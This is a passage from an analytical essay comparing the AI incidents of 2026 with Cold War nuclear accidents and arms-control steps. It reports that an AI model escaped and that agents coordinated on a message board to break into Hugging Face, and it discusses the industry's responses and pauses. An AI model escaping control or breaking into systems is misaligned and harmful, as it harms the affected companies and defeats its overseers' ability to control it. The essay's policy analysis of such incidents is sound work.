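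### Beside the nuclear accidents

OpenAI reacted faster than the Strategic Air Command, which kept armed bombers in the air for seven years after Goldsboro. Publicity probably helped, and the Goldsboro accident had received little. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and reported it to the police before anyone knew where it came from, much as the *Lucky Dragon*'s return to port made Bravo's fallout public. OpenAI also gave up less than a government would have by grounding bombers it believed were preventing a war. It still made some sacrifice, saying it would not sell shares to the public this year while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

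OpenAI saw agents using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but missed the warning, much as the air force had missed a warning about its locking pins before the Mars Bluff accident.

The 1963 test ban moved nuclear explosions underground and let the United States and the Soviet Union keep improving their weapons. Similarly, OpenAI has moved its training off the internet and can keep making its models more capable. Both rules address the harm that people noticed, but offline training does nothing about what a model might do after release.

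The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis is much weaker. In October 1962 two heads of government had reason to think their countries might be destroyed within days, and either could order his own side to stop. The break-in of July 2026 harmed one company and embarrassed another. The break-in is reasonable evidence about what a small AI accident can do, but a large one might bring a much stronger or more panicked reaction.

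### Early steps or repairs

On a hopeful view, the steps of 2026 are like the hotline, which the superpowers agreed to only weeks before the test ban. The outside assessors are gaining experience that inspectors under a future agreement would need, as the American power companies' institute did before Chernobyl. Company leaders also talk differently now. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI asked governments to help companies coordinate the pace of development. Yudkowsky and Soares were too pessimistic in one respect, because a model's escape did make news and stop some training.

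Sceptics argue that companies are repairing faults while the race continues. OpenAI chose its own pauses and decided when to end them. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it gave Astra its highest rating for hacking ability and set out the safeguards for releasing it. According to its list of safety announcements, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, seven weeks after a model had last escaped. Such models can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but people who doubt that warning shots bring restraint had predicted that an accident would become a reason to build more AI.

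So far the sceptical view fits the record better, since nobody has accepted a lasting limit on how capable a model may become. The hotline is also a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because the test ban that followed it was based on a text drafted before the Cuban crisis. The United States and China have published no comparable draft on AI. If a worse accident happened this winter, they could use an existing channel to tell each other about it, but they would have no prepared agreement to sign.
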